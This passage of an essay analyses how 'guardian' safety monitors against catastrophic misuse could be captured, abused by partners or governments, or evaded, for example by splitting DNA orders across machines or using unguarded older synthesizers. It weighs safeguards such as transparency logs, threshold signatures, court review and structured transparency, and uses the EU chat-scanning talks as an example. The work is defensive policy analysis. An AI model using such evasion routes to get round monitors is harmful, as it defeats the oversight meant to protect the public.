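In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then chose about a hundred companies and nine US government agencies to spy on. A captor who controlled the updates for guardians could be just as selective, for example by changing the rules only for opposition politicians.

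Guardians are safer if they come from many independent makers rather than one. Suppose each maker has a 5 per cent chance of being captured in a given year. With only one maker, there is a 5 per cent chance that a captor controls everybody's guardian. With 20 makers of equal size, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is captured, but capturing one gives control of only a twentieth of the guardians. The average person is equally likely to end up with a captured guardian in either case, but a captor is less likely to control everyone's at once, which is the main danger to a democracy. If one maker is captured, users of the other 19 products can still organize against the captor, and the victims can switch.

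Independence makes coverage harder to guarantee, however, because attackers can choose the laxest maker. Preventing this would require a minimum standard, and anyone who captured the regulator that set it could impose rules on all 20 makers. Governments could limit the damage by giving the regulator power only over a short list of weapons, though a parliament could later lengthen the list.

Independence is also rare in practice. Apple and Google make the operating systems for most of the world's smartphones, and a guardian from another company would need their permission to run on those phones. A country that wanted 20 independent guardians would have to stop these two companies from deciding which ones could run.

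### Abusive partners

An abusive partner needs no hacking skill to take over a personal guardian, because security designed to keep out strangers does little against someone who lives with the user. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews and focus groups with 89 people in New York, including survivors of abuse and the professionals who help them. It reports that many abusers used the ordinary menus of a phone or account. They knew the password, had forced the victim to reveal it, or had bought the phone themselves.

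Abusers can spy on their partners with monitoring software sold for other purposes. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee et al., 2018) identified several hundred apps that an abuser could use this way. Most were "dual-use" apps with a legitimate purpose, such as protecting children or finding a lost phone. None of the antivirus and anti-spyware tools tested reliably treated such apps as a threat. When specialists later checked the devices and accounts of 44 survivors, they found possible spyware, a compromised account or dangerous settings in 23 cases.

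These abuses are far more common than attempts at mass murder. The World Health Organization estimates that about a quarter of women who have had a partner have suffered physical or sexual violence from one. If a billion people had guardians and abusers took over one guardian in 1,000, there would be a million victims. A billion people would include about 1,000 would-be mass murderers, by Bostrom's guess.

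Letting victims remove a guardian would help protect them from an abuser who controls it, but attackers could then remove it too. If the guardian is tamper-proof, a victim could be stuck with one that an abuser has set up. Designers can avoid some of this conflict by limiting what the guardian can do. If it only blocks a few dangerous tasks, keeps no readable history and has no remote viewer, an abuser gains almost nothing by controlling it. An abuser would gain much more from a guardian that remembers years of someone's messages to judge their intent, though that memory might also help it recognize a long-planned attack.

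If a guardian sends alerts to a person, it should regularly show its user who receives them and let the user change the recipient without notifying the old one. These measures would not help someone whose partner checks their phone every evening.

### The European dispute over scanning messages

The European Union is negotiating who may search private messages, and on whose authority. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would require online services to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse material, and to detect grooming (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, negotiating paper, June 2026). According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), the original draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages, which both the European Parliament and the member states later rejected.

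Meanwhile, companies have relied on a temporary exception to European privacy law, which normally prevents them from searching private messages. The exception allowed voluntary searches from 2021 but lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the Parliament refused to extend it. The member states then sent an extension back to the Parliament for a second reading. European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains that rejecting it at that stage required an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the extension and 276 voted against doing so, so it survived. A proposal to limit scanning to suspects identified by the courts also fell short of an absolute majority, with 322 votes for and 255 against, according to a campaigner quoted by Tsai.

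The interim rules now last until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that the member states do not regard this exclusion as binding in the talks on a permanent law.

In those talks, the member states mostly want companies to be free to search all their users' unencrypted messages. At least nine states want this to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarized in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wants to limit searches to particular users and known material, and to require a judge's approval. Companies ordered to carry out such a search would have to comply.

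The protection of encrypted messages is not settled. News reports describe them as provisionally excluded from the permanent law, but according to the Council's June paper, the law covers encrypted services and creates no duty to decrypt messages or provide access to them. A company might still be free to scan encrypted messages even if it has no duty to. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning.

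Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026. As of 2 December, they had not agreed on the main points, and Reuter considered a deal by that date far from certain. One option under discussion would allow both voluntary scanning of everyone and broader compulsory orders. A campaigner told Reuter that this was not a compromise because it would add new measures to mass surveillance instead of replacing it. If the talks fail, the interim rules will continue.

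Child-protection groups have a strong case for scanning. The European Commission (2026) estimates that companies' reports prompt up to 80 per cent of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse. A judge can order a search only of somebody who is already under suspicion, and many abusers may come to the police's attention only because a company found an image. In *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, Rudl (2026) reports that EU member states fear detections will fall if searches must target individuals. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, believes that matching known images is effective and compatible with privacy. However, the Commission's figure covers companies' reports in general, so it doesn't show how many investigations depend on scanning private messages.

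The scientists who oppose mass scanning mostly question its accuracy and what it would lead to. More than 500 signed an open letter in September 2025. According to TechRadar, they warned that detectors would produce too many false positives and false negatives to use on hundreds of millions of people, and that on-device scanning could spread to other purposes. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 signed a new letter in December 2026. Their argument about accuracy is stronger for new images and grooming, which software has to interpret, than for copies of known images.

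Lawmakers trying to prevent catastrophic misuse would face the same choice between searching everyone and searching only suspects. Court-approved searches would protect innocent people but miss a loner whom nobody suspects. The European case also shows how fragile a legal limit can be. A temporary exception introduced in 2021 now runs until 2028, although more members of the Parliament voted in July to reject it than to keep it. Months after the Parliament protected encrypted messages in the interim rules, the member states were considering whether to leave that protection out of the permanent ones.

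### Publishing the rules and auditing them

The simplest remedy for capture is to publish what the system looks for. A public log can also stop someone who has captured the system from secretly changing one person's guardian. The maker adds a hash of every update to a log that nobody can alter without detection, and each device refuses any update whose hash is not in the log. Apple uses a similar log for the servers that run its more demanding AI features.

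A log shows that the rules have changed, but it may not show what the change does. Outsiders cannot read a classifier's billions of weights the way they can read a list of banned words. Publishing a detector also lets attackers practise against it. Governments may even forbid disclosure. In early 2025, according to *The Washington Post*, the British government secretly ordered Apple to create access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users but could not legally confirm that it had received the order.

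Independent auditors can examine what a company or state cannot publish. The American oversight board that found little use for the NSA's telephone records had access to secret files, and its report helped end the programme. But an auditor's independence depends on the government. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An audit also checks a system only at one moment, and anyone who has captured the system can change it afterwards.

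The same problem appears in the European talks. The Parliament wants the authorities that supervise scanning to be functionally independent, but the member states refuse because they may want to give the job to the police.

### Dividing control of updates

Threshold signatures can prevent any single person from changing the rules. For example, five organizations could each hold part of a signing key, and guardians would accept an update only if at least three of them approved it. The internet's address system already protects its most important key similarly. Several people from different countries must take part in a ceremony before anyone can use it.

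Suppose each of the five organizations has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and an independent 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when an urgent repair is needed. If an update needs three approvals, there is about a 0.9 per cent chance that enough organizations are corrupt to approve a harmful one, and about a 0.9 per cent chance that too few are available to approve the repair. Requiring all five approvals lowers the first risk to 0.001 per cent but raises the second to 41 per cent.

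These figures no longer hold if one government can compel all five organizations. The organizations should therefore be in different countries and have different interests. They could include a civil liberties group, a medical association and a security agency. They would also need enough technical skill to understand what they were signing, or all five may trust the maker's description.

### Asking a court

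A judge can stop the police from opening someone's records without good reason, but a judge who hears only the government's side may be easy to persuade. The secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its supporters reply that it makes the government revise weak applications, and the court counted substantial changes to about 24 per cent of applications in one three-month period. But it also repeatedly approved the bulk collection of telephone records, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized that collection.

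Courts cannot approve each automatic check by a billion guardians, but they could decide what happens after each flag, before anyone learns the user's name. Spending an hour on each of the million innocent people flagged by the detector in the earlier example would take about 600 full-time judges. This is affordable, but almost every case would be a false alarm. Judges might become so used to false alarms that they dismiss the real attacker, or they might approve everything for fear of being blamed for a catastrophe.

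### Revealing only the answer

Structured transparency is an attempt to let people learn the answer to an agreed question without learning anything else. Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, divide this into five requirements:

1. Input privacy means that those who process the data cannot read it.
2. Output privacy means that those who receive the answer cannot work out the underlying data from it.
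3. Input verification shows that the data is genuine.
4. Output verification shows that the system performed the agreed calculation.
5. Flow governance determines who can change the question and who gets the answer.

A salary survey illustrates input privacy. A worker who earns 40,000 splits her salary into three numbers that add up to it, such as 90,000, −70,000 and 20,000, and sends one to each of three computers. Her colleagues do the same. Each computer adds the numbers it received and publishes the total. The three totals add up to the workers' combined salary, although no computer has seen anybody's pay. If the workers choose their numbers properly at random, each salary stays private unless all three computers pool what they received.

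More complicated versions of this method can compare lists or run a classifier, though they need much more computing power. They could let guardians detect when several harmless-looking actions are dangerous together, as a central monitor can, without creating a database of what everyone does.

The method controls how much people learn, but it doesn't ensure that their questions are legitimate. A government could use the same calculation to identify everyone who attended two banned meetings. Repeated questions can also reveal private data. Someone who asks for a group's total salary with and without one worker can subtract to find her pay. A bare "yes" isn't enough to justify an arrest, as Levy and Robinson point out about unexplained scores, so the system must eventually reveal some evidence to a person.

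### One alarm from start to finish

A combined design works best for a hazardous tool, where the list of forbidden results is short. Suppose a student uses a benchtop DNA synthesizer to order a sequence that matches part of a dangerous virus. The alarm could pass through these steps:

1. The guardian in the synthesizer blocks the job and tells the student why. Nobody else learns about it.
2. The guardian asks for a permit. If the student's laboratory has a valid one for this virus, the machine makes the DNA.
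3. Without a permit, the student can cancel or request a review. A reviewer sees the sequence and the student's explanation, but not the student's name or other work, and must answer within a day. In a declared outbreak, the limit is ten minutes.
4. Cancelling does not end the check, because an attacker might order the virus in pieces from several machines. The machines therefore send encrypted fragments to three independent bodies, which jointly calculate whether recent blocked and completed orders fit together into a listed virus. They learn only yes or no.
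5. If the answer is yes, a judge receives the matching sequences and any explanations, still without names. An independent advocate argues for the users' privacy.
6. If the judge finds good reason for suspicion, the judge and one of the three bodies combine their keys to reveal the names. The police receive the names and the relevant orders, but nothing else from the machines.
7. The user eventually learns of the disclosure and can challenge it. Auditors publish the number of alarms at each step and what became of them.

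Most honest users would never get beyond the second or third step. The first step would stop an impulsive attacker, and the fourth might catch a patient one who split the order. A captured reviewer could approve one bad job but could not look up a former girlfriend, and an abusive partner would gain nothing from the synthesizer. A ministry that wanted to search for something else would have to persuade the keyholders to sign a new list and record the change in public.

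### Where trust would still rest

The design still depends on whoever writes the list of dangerous sequences. The full list could not be published safely, because it might show attackers what to make. Auditors would have to confirm in private that every entry was dangerous, and the public would have to trust the auditors. Users and police would also have to trust the maker of the security chip, since a hidden flaw in the chip could defeat every later safeguard.

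Permits are another weak point, because a malicious insider may hold a valid one. The scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters probably would have, so his order would have passed the second step. The laboratory could require a second scientist to approve the most dangerous work, which would stop a lone insider but not two working together.

Anyone who can find an old synthesizer without a guardian can avoid the system. Governments would need to buy back or license the older machines, and the combined design would not help them find one in a garage. If they extended the design to every laptop to close such gaps, they would have to replace the short list of viruses with judgements about people's intentions. Auditors could then no longer check the rules entry by entry, and the keyholders would be approving rules whose effects none of them could fully predict.
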